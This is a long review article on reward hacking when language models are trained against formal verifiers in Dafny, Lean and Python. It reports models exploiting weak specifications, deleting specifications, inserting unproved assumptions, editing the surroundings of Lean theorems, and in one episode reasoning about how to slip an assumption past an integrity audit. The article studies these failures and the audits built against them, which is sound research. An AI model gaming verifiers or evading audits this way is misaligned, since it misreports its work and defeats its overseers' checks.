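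Before training, the average reward on the validation tasks was 0.022. After 430 steps it was 0.581. Because of the partial credit, this isn't quite a pass rate. If v is the share of programs that verified, and all the others compiled, then

v + 0.1 (1 − v) = 0.581,

which gives v ≈ 0.534. If none of the others compiled, v is 0.581. So between 53% and 58% of the programs verified, compared with at most about 2% before training.

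Tan then inspected the model's answers to five validation tasks, which the training software had logged throughout the run. One was a packing puzzle whose postcondition required only that the result not be negative. The model's program set the result to 0. Dafny correctly accepted it, as it had the one-line program for the ladder puzzle. Silva and colleagues had gone looking for the ladder program, whereas this one came out of ordinary training. The prompt also described the puzzle, so the model had information about what people wanted, but the reward didn't depend on it.

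Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function that computed ab − a − b + 1 from the farm's dimensions a and b, and the postcondition required the method to return the same number. The model's program just called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but it is a different kind of failure. The specification allows only one output for any given dimensions, so if the formula is right, the program is right. But even with a correct formula, the task is useless as a training exercise, because the model can earn the reward without working anything out.

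Tan also defines a *strict success* as a program that verifies, leaves the specification unchanged and contains no instruction to skip a proof. The *hack rate* is the share of verified programs that aren't strict successes. The program that returns 0 is a strict success, so it doesn't count as a hack. Because the hack rate covers only altered specifications and skipped proofs, a model could exploit every weak specification and still have a hack rate of zero.

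Five tasks are less than 2% of the validation set, too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from programs like the one that returns 0. Weak specifications were probably common, since these tasks were translated from programming puzzles, as were those in VeriEquivBench, where Silva and colleagues found most specifications to be weak. But the translations differ, so the same may not be true here.

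#### Why exploitable tasks can dominate training

The way the training algorithm learns may have made matters worse. Tan used a variant of GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same task and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers get the same reward, the group teaches the model nothing. With a pass/fail reward, if each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group of K answers includes both passes and failures is

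1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose the model can pass one task only by solving it honestly, which it does in 2% of attempts. With eight answers per group, as in this experiment, about 15% of groups include a pass. Suppose a second task has a weak specification and half of the model's attempts pass. More than 99% of its groups then contain both passes and failures. Early in training, the model therefore learns mostly from the weakly specified task, although a pass receives the same reward on both.

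This is another way the fourth premise can become true. Exploitable tasks supply more of the training signal, and habits learned on them can spread to other tasks. The effect weakens once the model passes the exploitable tasks nearly every time, because the groups are then uniform again. Tan makes a similar point about easy and exploitable tasks to explain why the reward rose so quickly.

The logged programs are consistent with this account. Early in the run, the model's answers became short and then changed little from one checkpoint to the next. They also became more likely to compile without verifying, which earned the 0.1 points. However, a model that had found the right solution to an easy task would likely also give short, repetitive answers.

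### Filtering out weak specifications

For the next experiment, Tan started with a wider collection of 2,334 tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one on its difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Keeping only tasks with acceptable ratings left 1,149. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, the source of the original puzzles, passed, though some of the others may have been too easy rather than too weakly specified.

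On the filtered tasks, the same 7-billion-parameter model started with a validation reward of 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 may not be due entirely to exploits, because the filter had removed easy tasks as well as badly specified ones, and the model now had to give its answer in a stricter format. The fall from 0.247 to 0.097 isn't evidence of a Goodhart effect, because the model was also getting worse at the proxy itself. Its reward on the training tasks fell from 0.197 to 0.090 over the same period.

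Tan writes in the abstract that a later method, which showed the model Dafny's error messages and allowed it up to four attempts, raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. These numbers come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7% is the 7-billion-parameter model's final reward on a single attempt, which includes 0.1 points for each program that merely compiled. A model could score 0.097 if 97% of its programs compiled and none verified. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model verified within four attempts. The fair comparison is with the 5.4% that the same model verified before training.

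The extra attempts themselves contributed little. In the logged validation episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. After a failure, the model often replaced its program with an almost empty one.

Filtering made the reward a better guide to what people wanted, but harder to learn from, because fewer tasks were easy to pass. The filtering also relied on a language model's judgment of what each specification meant. Tan warns that the automatic checks for tampering can't fully detect specifications that are too weak or give away the answer.

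### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

Ma and colleagues tackled the shortage of signal by changing the reward. When a proof fails, the verifier reports which obligations it couldn't establish, so a program can earn credit for the rest. For each kind of obligation c, such as postconditions or safety conditions, let N_c be the number that the task requires and e_c the number that failed. The share established is

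r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c,

and the *obligation ratio* is the weighted average of these shares over the kinds that occur in the task:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c.

When the model has to write both the code and its proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. If a task has two postconditions and four safety conditions, and the verifier proves everything except one postcondition, then Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A pass/fail reward would give this program zero, the same as a program for which the verifier proved nothing.

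Partial credit is also a proxy, and Ma and colleagues had to close several loopholes in it. They set the number of obligations before the model starts because the model could otherwise raise its score by adding trivial ones, such as the loop invariant "true". They chose unequal weights because, with equal weights, a program with nothing proved about its postcondition could score about as well as one with its postcondition proved for a simple case.

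For tasks in which the model only has to complete the proof, the researchers also test whether its annotations establish the intermediate facts in a known proof. Inserting each fact into the program as an extra loop invariant made this test too easy. A verifier may assume a loop's invariants while checking that each iteration preserves them, so the inserted facts could be used in their own proofs. Programs with deliberately empty annotations passed most of these tests. When the researchers inserted the facts as separate assertions instead, the pass rate for these programs fell to about a third of its earlier level.

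### An audit that overrules the verifier

To stop a model from changing what it has to prove, Ma and colleagues run an integrity audit on every submission. It compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and looks for anything the model has added that tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof. If either check fails, the submission loses points even if the verifier accepted it. The penalties and a bonus for complete proofs produce this order:

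| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The program verifies and passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| The proof is honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| The program verifies, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| The model submits nothing | −1.5 |
| The model assumes something it should have proved | −2 or lower |

If only altered specifications had lost points, the model might have stopped submitting anything when most of its attempts scored near zero. Submitting nothing therefore scores worse than any honest attempt, but better than a submission that assumes the conclusion.

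The main comparison used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, and DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. Ma and colleagues removed the code and proofs, kept the specifications, and held back 124 tasks for evaluation. The untrained model produced programs that passed verification on 66.1% of these tasks. Training with the new reward raised this to 93.5%, while a pass/fail reward with otherwise identical settings reached 71.0%, or 28 fewer tasks. The trained results are probably all somewhat inflated, because each comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the same 124 tasks. When the model only had to complete the proof, the two rewards gave similar results, at 76.7% and 75.2%.

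The 93.5% rate also depended on help from a second model that specialized in proof annotations. Without that model, the rate was 88.7%. In 165 of 1,589 evaluation episodes, the main model's submission failed but the specialist's version verified, usually with the same code. Such help could also reduce the advantage that trivial programs get from having trivial proofs.

Partial credit helps training produce programs that satisfy the specification, but it doesn't change the specification. A fully verified program scores 3 whether it is a genuine solution or an exploit.

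#### How often the audit caught something

At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. By the end, the failure rate for the 35-billion-parameter model was near zero. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on repairs to real Python projects, the failure rate ended at 0.4% when the model wrote both code and proof.

Some of the early failures weren't attempts to cheat. In one logged episode, the audit rejected a program because the model had turned a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop, although its task was only to add annotations. In another, some of the model's reasoning had ended up in the program file. So the fall in audit failures partly reflects the model learning to follow instructions.

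Two attempts later in the first of these episodes, the model submitted a nearly empty program and removed the specification as well. Dafny had nothing to prove, so it reported success. A reward based only on Dafny's verdict would have given the full score, but the audit detected the missing specification and the score was −0.6. On its next attempt, the model restored the original program, added the missing invariant and earned the full 3 points.

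A more worrying episode involved a task that no program could complete. One method had to return a natural number z with x < z² < y, for any natural numbers x and y with y − x > 2. This is impossible for x = 4 and y = 8, because no square lies strictly between them. The model's reasoning reached this conclusion, but the model then inserted an assumption that made Dafny accept the whole program anyway. The audit rejected the program, which scored −3. On the next turn, the model's reasoning turned to whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit, but it ran out of space before submitting another program.

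This specification is what Silva and colleagues call infeasible. It would mostly waste a human programmer's time, but it is more dangerous under optimization. No honest program can pass, so if the reward depends only on the verifier's verdict, tampering with the proof is the only way to earn it.

The part of the audit that compares specifications is fairly robust because its expected result is known exactly. The search for unproved assumptions relies on a list of forbidden constructs for each programming language, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the search can only be as good as that list.

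### What an integrity audit cannot catch

The audit takes the original specification as given. If that specification requires only a nonnegative result, a program that always returns 0 passes both the verifier and the audit and earns 3 points. Ma and colleagues state that whether the specification is the right one "remains a human responsibility". The 93.5% therefore measures how often programs provably meet their specifications, which may differ from how often they do what the specifications' writers intended.

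SWE-Proof shows that a weak specification doesn't always lead to an exploit. Each of its tasks includes a small Python program that models how the repaired software should behave, with a specification for Nagini, a Python verifier. One task concerns an operation that renames a database table. The program must return an empty list of operations if the name doesn't change, and a list of at least one operation if it does. According to a comment in the specification, its writers deliberately left the exact number and order of operations open.

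A program that returned a single operation whenever the name actually changed would satisfy the specification. In a logged episode, however, the model made three attempts, and each included the table rename and an operation for every dependent relation, such as a reference from another table. Nagini rejected the first attempt because it couldn't establish that the loop adding those dependent operations was allowed to modify the list. The model could have left them out, which would have removed the rejected line and still met the specification.

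A model might behave this way if its behavior starts out close to that of human programmers, who usually try to do the whole job. One episode can't show how common this is, or whether longer training would erode it. But it is useful evidence to weigh against the program that returns 0, because in both cases the specification was weak and the verifier made it harder to finish a program that did the whole job.

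For each specification, SWE-Proof required the reference program to pass verification and a model of the software before the repair to fail. The second check shows that the specification excludes the original bug, but not that it excludes other wrong programs, including the one that returns a single operation.

#### Proofs compared with hidden tests

In another experiment on SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues asked the model for both a verified Nagini program and a patch to the real Python project. They graded the patch with the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. Such tests are a separate, though incomplete, measure of what people wanted.

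The run without the proof specialist ended with a higher share of verified Nagini programs than the run with it, but a lower share of patches that passed the tests. Without the specialist, verification rose from 84.4% to 89.9% between the first and last evaluations, while the share of passing patches barely changed, from 62.4% to 63.3%. With the specialist, verification rose from 76.1% to 87.2%, and the share of passing patches rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

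Nagini checks the small model program, not the patch, so the proof can be correct even when the patch is wrong. The gap between 89.9% and 63.3% is therefore closer to the problem of a proof that relies on an inaccurate description of the real system than to a measure of weak specifications. The reward in both runs also included points for passing tests, so the rising numbers in the assisted run do not show that optimizing for proofs produces better patches.

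### Changing the surroundings of a proof

In theorem proving, people usually supply the statement and the model writes only the proof. The model may still have room to cheat, because the definitions, imported libraries and other commands in a Lean file can affect what the theorem means or how Lean processes it.

LongCat-Flash-Prover is a 560-billion-parameter theorem-proving model from Meituan, a Chinese technology company. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, report that its pass rate on the training problems rose sharply around step 80 of reinforcement learning. The model had learned to get proofs accepted by editing what surrounded the target theorem. The reward required the file to compile and the theorem to match the original, but it left the model free to change everything else around the theorem.

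The researchers sorted the tricks into nine patterns. Some changed the meaning of terms in the theorem, some introduced assumptions missing from the original problem, and others stopped Lean from processing part of the file or switched off safety checks. They then wrote a stricter check that analyzes the structure of the whole file and compares it with the original problem, added it to the reward, and restarted training from step 80.

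To measure the difference, they had one model from each version of the training write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

| Checks passed | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The file also passes the stricter check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

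With the original reward, about 71% of the proofs that passed the first two checks failed the third (713 of 999). The repaired reward quickly reduced that share to about 29% (203 of 702).

The model trained on the original reward also produced fewer proofs that passed every check, 286 compared with 499. If training had only shifted probability from failures to passes, as in the conditioning result, valid proofs should have become more common along with the fake ones. The shortfall probably arose because a trick for getting any theorem accepted earns a reward on every problem, while a mathematical idea helps with only a few, so training reinforces the trick much more often. The comparison involves one training run of each kind, and the researchers didn't test this explanation.

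This is the largest measured case here of optimization favoring unwanted passes. It doesn't show that the theorems were badly stated, because the same tricks would have worked with perfect statements. There was no reliable check that the model had proved the original statements. Lean's developers recommend comparing untrusted proofs with a trusted copy of the theorem, which addresses this problem.

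The sudden jump in the pass rate also alerted the researchers to the problem. Exploiting weak specifications may not produce such a warning. In Tan's experiment, the rise in reward from 0.022 to 0.581 looked like ordinary progress until someone read the programs.

#### Hidden assumptions in a proof search

The same problem can persist after training ends. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) compared two ways of using existing models, without training any. Plain sampling generates many proofs independently, while their tree search breaks a theorem into smaller goals and spends more attempts on branches that look promising. They counted a proof as successful if it compiled and its text didn't contain `sorry`, the word Lean users write to mark a missing proof.

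Vamshi and Yang then traced the assumptions behind every successful proof. Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, turned out to depend on an unproved assumption even though the word didn't appear in them. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the audit removed this many:

| Attempts per problem | Removed from plain sampling | Removed from tree search |
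|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Other researchers had already reported in 2025 that this model exploited a flaw in an older version of Lean that let an automated step leave a gap without flagging it. Anyone who uses a trained model can therefore inherit such shortcuts, even if they never reward the model themselves.

The tree search had more proofs removed at both budgets. It uses successful compilation to decide where to search next, which could steer it toward branches where the shortcut works. But Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference to the search method, and the counts alone can't establish that the method caused it.

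Lean had recorded the unproved assumption behind these proofs, and the audit found it by checking that record, so the proofs had not exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. The mistake was to treat successful compilation and a search for one word as enough to show that a proof was complete.

### Exploiting the checker itself

The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 was different because the kernel accepted an invalid proof. It didn't come from a training run. Three days after Ramana Kumar published it, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from "False" in Lean's logic, so a model that found such a proof during training could use it to pass every problem.

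A checker bug would be more valuable to an optimizer than a weak specification, which helps with only one task. But such a bug is also harder to find, and independent checkers can expose it. The Collatz proof combined two unrelated bugs to get past both Lean's official kernel and an outdated version of the independent checker nanoda. It put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted where the official kernel failed to inspect it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug only a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was coincidental but, according to de Moura, can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

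Developers can use the same ability to find and fix mistakes. After the incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more in Lean's kernel. It found several, and Lean's developers fixed them all. None of them affected nanoda, which a public service for comparing proofs with trusted statements now runs by default.

Some people suggested restricting the programming features that had allowed the Collatz proof to reach the faulty part of the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could reach it without those features, for example by writing a compiled file directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs without relying on any other part of Lean.

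## When the optimizer also writes the specification

In the experiments above, the model could exploit a weak specification but didn't write it. Some newer systems start from a request in ordinary language and have AI write the specification, the program and the proof. The verifier then checks only that the program matches a specification that AI also wrote.

A model that writes the specification can create a gap in it, instead of having to find one in a fixed specification. For example, if asked to sort a list, it could write the postcondition "true", which any terminating program satisfies.

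Milder weakening also usually makes a specification easier to meet, because every program that satisfies a postcondition also satisfies any weaker one it implies. Suppose a model writes a strong specification in 90% of its attempts and a weak one in the other 10%, and completes the proof for 5% of the strong ones and 95% of the weak ones. Then 4.5% of all attempts pass with a strong specification and 9.5% pass with a weak one. About two-thirds of the passes have a weak specification, compared with a tenth of the attempts. This happens even without a reward for speed or short code, because attempts with strong specifications fail more often.

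When a model writes both the program and its specification, verification also stops catching misread requests, which can occur without any optimization pressure. Suppose a customer asks for a list in ascending order and the model misreads the request as descending. A specification written by someone else would require ascending order, so the program wouldn't verify, and the failure would expose the mistake. A model that also writes the specification will repeat the mistake there, and the proof will succeed.

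### Specifications for existing code

The incentive is easiest to see when the model only has to specify a finished program, which is the task *SpecRL* addresses in Dafny. The postcondition "true" passes for every program, so if the reward depends only on verification, "true" earns as much as an accurate description.

SpecRL therefore adds a second score. It runs the program on an input, records the output, and replaces it with one that the program could never produce for that input. For a method that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty, four such tests are:

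| Input | Real output | False output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Empty array | −1 | 99 |

The score is the share of false outputs that the specification rejects. Suppose a specification covers only nonempty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, so it scores 0.25. Also requiring the result to be one of the elements raises the score to 0.75, and covering the empty array can raise it to 1.

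On a benchmark unlike the training data, specifications from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward verified about 50% more often than those from a model that had only learned from examples. Their score for rejecting false outputs was about 26% higher. But an output counts as false here only because it differs from what the program produces. If the program has a bug, the specification can verify only if it permits the buggy output, and the reward favors describing the bug exactly.

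### What "verified" can mean

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three properties that a single verification rate can hide:

| Property | How they check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts the program | Dafny reports no errors | The program may have no postcondition |
| The proof is tied to a stated specification | A postcondition names a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file | The predicate may be too weak, or simply wrong |
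| The specification is faithful to the requirement | They run hidden tests, or try the postcondition on right and wrong outputs | The tests may miss cases |

A predicate is a named condition, such as "this is the largest element". If someone defines that predicate to accept any nonnegative number, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 has the first two properties but not the third.

Vempaty and colleagues first reproduced a published pipeline in which a model writes solutions in Dafny and a compiler translates them into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short tasks in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 solutions, or 99.1%, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones were tied to a predicate or function in the specification. The shares on two other Python benchmarks were 2.7% and 2.3%.

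Much of this comes from the pipeline's prompt. The prompt's example is a method with no postcondition, followed by lines giving the expected results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model followed the example, and 94.7% of its accepted solutions had no postcondition. For those solutions, Dafny proved properties such as termination but nothing general about the output.

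Vempaty and colleagues stress that failing the middle check also doesn't show that a proof is empty. A postcondition stating directly that the result is twice the input fails because it doesn't name a predicate from the specification file. A postcondition that does name one passes even if the predicate is always true. The 94.7% figure is therefore more informative than the 1.9% figure.

Most of the programs were correct anyway, with 92.6% of all attempts passing HumanEval's own tests and 77.4% passing a larger set. The model could clearly write good code, but Dafny's acceptance of a program was almost no evidence that the program was correct.

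Vempaty and colleagues built the second pipeline themselves. Separate agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, write the specification, the program and the proof, and the pipeline accepts only components that pass the middle check. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the programs whose components had all passed verification. On MBPP-Rust, a set of small programming tasks, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%). On LeetCode problems from a benchmark called VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%).

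A wrong or incomplete specification could cause such a failure, but so could the translation from Dafny to Rust or an error in the tests. The researchers don't estimate how many failures each cause explains.

They also examined the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had been verified and had passed the hidden tests. They compared the preconditions with the intended ones and ran the postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 (41%) passed every check. The fault in the rest presumably lies mostly in the specifications, since the code had already passed the tests. Like IronFleet's code, these programs do more than their specifications require.

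### Prompting and optimization pressure

A poor specification can come from a prompt, a misunderstanding or optimization, and the results for the first pipeline suggest it was mainly the prompt. If the model had been dropping postconditions to avoid difficult proofs, one would expect fewer of them on harder benchmarks. Instead, the share of accepted solutions with a postcondition was 5.3% on HumanEval and about twice that on the hardest benchmark. The pipeline does return rejected code to the model for repair, which creates some pressure to write whatever verifies. Vempaty and colleagues didn't vary the prompt, so they can't determine which cause was responsible.

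An early version of the researchers' own pipeline is a more likely case of optimization pressure. It was supposed to tie every proof to a specification, but about 27% of the verified components did not meet this requirement. In one example, the postcondition required only a non-negative result, so an incorrect program that set the result to 0 passed verification. A repair loop that stops when Dafny accepts the code could easily produce this. However, the researchers say confirming the 27% figure would require the original records, and they didn't compare runs with more and fewer repairs.

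Clearer evidence comes from *autoformalization*, the use of AI to translate ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate mathematical problems into Lean statements, but not to prove them. A translation received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it as well formed and a language model judged it consistent with the original problem, and 0 otherwise.

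When the researchers removed the consistency judgment from the reward, the model quickly learned to write the same simple statement for every problem. Lean accepted the statement, but it was unrelated to the problems. When they instead removed Lean's check, the model copied text from the problem, which was faithful but not formal. The runs differed in their reward, so the prompt is unlikely to have caused the irrelevant statements.

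One statement earned the reward on every problem, as with the tricks that LongCat-Flash-Prover learned. Huang and colleagues had also dropped the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model near its original behavior. Their result shows how far optimization can go when the reward doesn't depend on faithfulness at all. A smaller flaw in the reward might have a much milder effect.

With both checks in place, training improved a 7-billion-parameter model's translations of problems from university textbooks. The share that compiled rose from 3.7% to 18.6%, and the share that also passed a separate model's consistency check rose from 2.4% to 9.6%. Compilation improved more, and about half of the statements that compiled after training still failed the consistency check.

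The consistency judge is itself a fallible proxy. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level problems, the judge used for evaluation rejected 79.7% of deliberately falsified translations. If its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects eight wrong translations in a row is

0.797⁸ ≈ 0.16.

A system that generates wrong translations until the judge approves one would therefore get one approved within eight attempts 84% of the time. This is the same problem as optimizing against a reward model, and it returns whenever a learned judge decides whether a specification is faithful. Huang and colleagues avoid it in their evaluation by submitting only the first translation that compiles.

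Other projects use similar defenses. *ReForm* (2025) also rewards a translation only if it compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the original, and it trains the translator to criticize its own drafts. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write specifications that come with tests. *AuXSpec* doesn't count tests that never use the specification, because a test that only checks whether "true" is true will always pass.

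*SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) reports that most work on autoformalization measures only whether statements compile. A model that wrote the same irrelevant statement for every problem would get an excellent score on that measure, as long as the statement compiled.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a subtler failure from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A translator was given the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number, which the original step did not. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is vacuously true and the false step becomes provable.

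Every specially trained translator tested on the benchmark made similar silent corrections, and those best at translating correct statements made them most often. Optimization pressure may have caused this, but so may training on examples that were nearly all true. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile but translated only 60.5% faithfully. The gap shows how much a compilation rate can overstate success, but it doesn't identify the cause.

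### Two questions about a formalized proof

When AI translates a whole mathematical proof into Lean, people can trust the theorem if its formal statement expresses the intended result, because any valid proof of that statement will do. But the Lean proof can confirm that the written argument is right only if it follows the same steps.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, focus on the second question. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that

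x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1

and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean confirmed it, but the written proof is still wrong.

An AI system that revises its translation of a written proof until Lean accepts it will tend to depart from that proof, because Lean checks only the translation. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. So optimization favors unfaithful translations even when the theorem itself is fixed.

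Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published both a written paper and a Lean proof, and the researchers found that the two differ in places. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean results need m + 5, which is a weaker claim. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a pressure term using one quantity, while the Lean bound also depends on a second quantity and comes from a different argument.

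They write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, but they argue that the Lean proof doesn't establish this, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. The weaker lemma was evidently strong enough for the Lean proof. Unlike freedom to choose the final statement, freedom to choose intermediate statements is harmless to the final theorem, because Lean still has to derive that theorem from them.

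That distinction also limits what the paper implies about formal verification in general. A program's users mainly care whether the right theorem has been proved, and rarely whether the proof follows someone's informal reasoning. Mathematicians often care about both, since they hope to reuse the ideas in a proof.

#### Why faithful translation is hard in general

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can always translate mathematics faithfully. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

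p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. When k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide this for every such polynomial, even with access to a solution of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

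Lean may accept a translation anyway. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the number the textbook describes does not exist. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, and Lean proves the identity.

The result rules out a translator that handles every text correctly, but it doesn't imply that most translations are wrong. A cautious translator could require a proof that n exists and decline to translate if it can't find one. It would reject some sound texts, just as Dafny and Verus reject some correct programs. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a faithful translator must sometimes decline, but they object to systems that keep guessing until Lean accepts something.

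Practical failures are better evidence of the current situation. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote several responses from the Lean community. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy examined the book and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material and found that the results it proved were exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

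These complaints concern the first question, whether the formal statements are the intended ones, and the failure is more serious than the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. Meta had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful, but those systems evidently missed a great deal. Still, the quoted comments cover only part of the collection and are not a systematic audit.

A theorem's statement can be easy to check even when its formal proof is very long. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, so hardly anyone could compare all of it with a written proof. But the theorem takes one line: no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. An expert can check that statement and the few definitions it uses, and Lean can check the rest.

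### Properties chosen before the proof

A model that writes its own specification can still do useful work. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a software toolkit, which led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Developers can confirm each bug in the code itself even if the specification was incomplete, but a claim that no bugs remain depends entirely on the specification. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug.

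A much larger project avoided most of this problem by fixing the property in advance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal verification company, on 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing widely used software. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker like Lean.

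For every library, the property was that the program exits normally on any input below a size limit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude didn't have to interpret what each library was for, and it couldn't make a proof easier by choosing a weaker property. If a bug violated the property, someone had to fix the bug before the proof could succeed. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

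EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modeled environment with a RISC-V processor and Linux. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But they don't directly cover the versions compiled for other kinds of processor, which most servers and personal computers use.

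A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A library function that did nothing would satisfy the no-crash property, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about its result. This matters little for existing libraries, which programmers wrote to do a job, but it could matter for the fixes, because the easiest way to stop a function from crashing is sometimes to make it do less. People still need to check that a repaired library works.

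OpenNET reports that Claude was also used in the same project to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This is a stricter requirement than the theorem about lean-zip, which requires only that decompression reverse compression. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy that theorem without compressing anything. The standard is also independent of Claude, since people wrote it decades earlier. But it is in English, so somebody had to translate it into a formal specification, and the proof is only as faithful to the standard as that translation.

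## Whether stronger optimizers make specification gaps more dangerous

The model that learned to return 0 for Tan's packing puzzle was a far weaker optimizer than the Claude model that wrote proofs for open-source libraries. Whether a gap in a specification becomes more dangerous as optimizers get stronger depends on what "stronger" and "dangerous" mean.

An optimizer can be stronger because it makes more attempts at each task, has had more training against the verifier, or uses an underlying model that is better at writing programs and proofs. The danger depends on how often optimization produces an exploit and how much harm each exploit does. A program that always answers 0 to the ladder puzzle is easy to find, but anyone who runs it a few times will notice the problem. A password check that leaks information through its running time may turn up less often but do more damage.

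### More attempts

Suppose that each try produces an honest pass with probability h, an exploit with probability e, and otherwise a failure. A system keeps trying until something passes the verifier. The chance that the first pass comes on try k and is an exploit is (1 − h − e)^(k−1) × e. Adding this up over every k gives

e / (h + e).

If the system is limited to n tries, it finds a pass with probability 1 − (1 − h − e)^n, and exploits still make up e/(h + e) of those passes. Allowing more tries therefore produces more exploits, but on a single task it doesn't make a pass less trustworthy.

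Over a mixed set of tasks, they do. Take an invented set of 50 easy tasks, with h = 0.2 and e = 0.002, and 50 hard ones, with h = 0.001 and e = 0.002. The expected results are:

| Tries allowed per task | Tasks passed | Passes that are exploits | Exploits' share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 46.2 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 100 | 63.0 | 9.1 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 97.5 | 32.2 | 33% |

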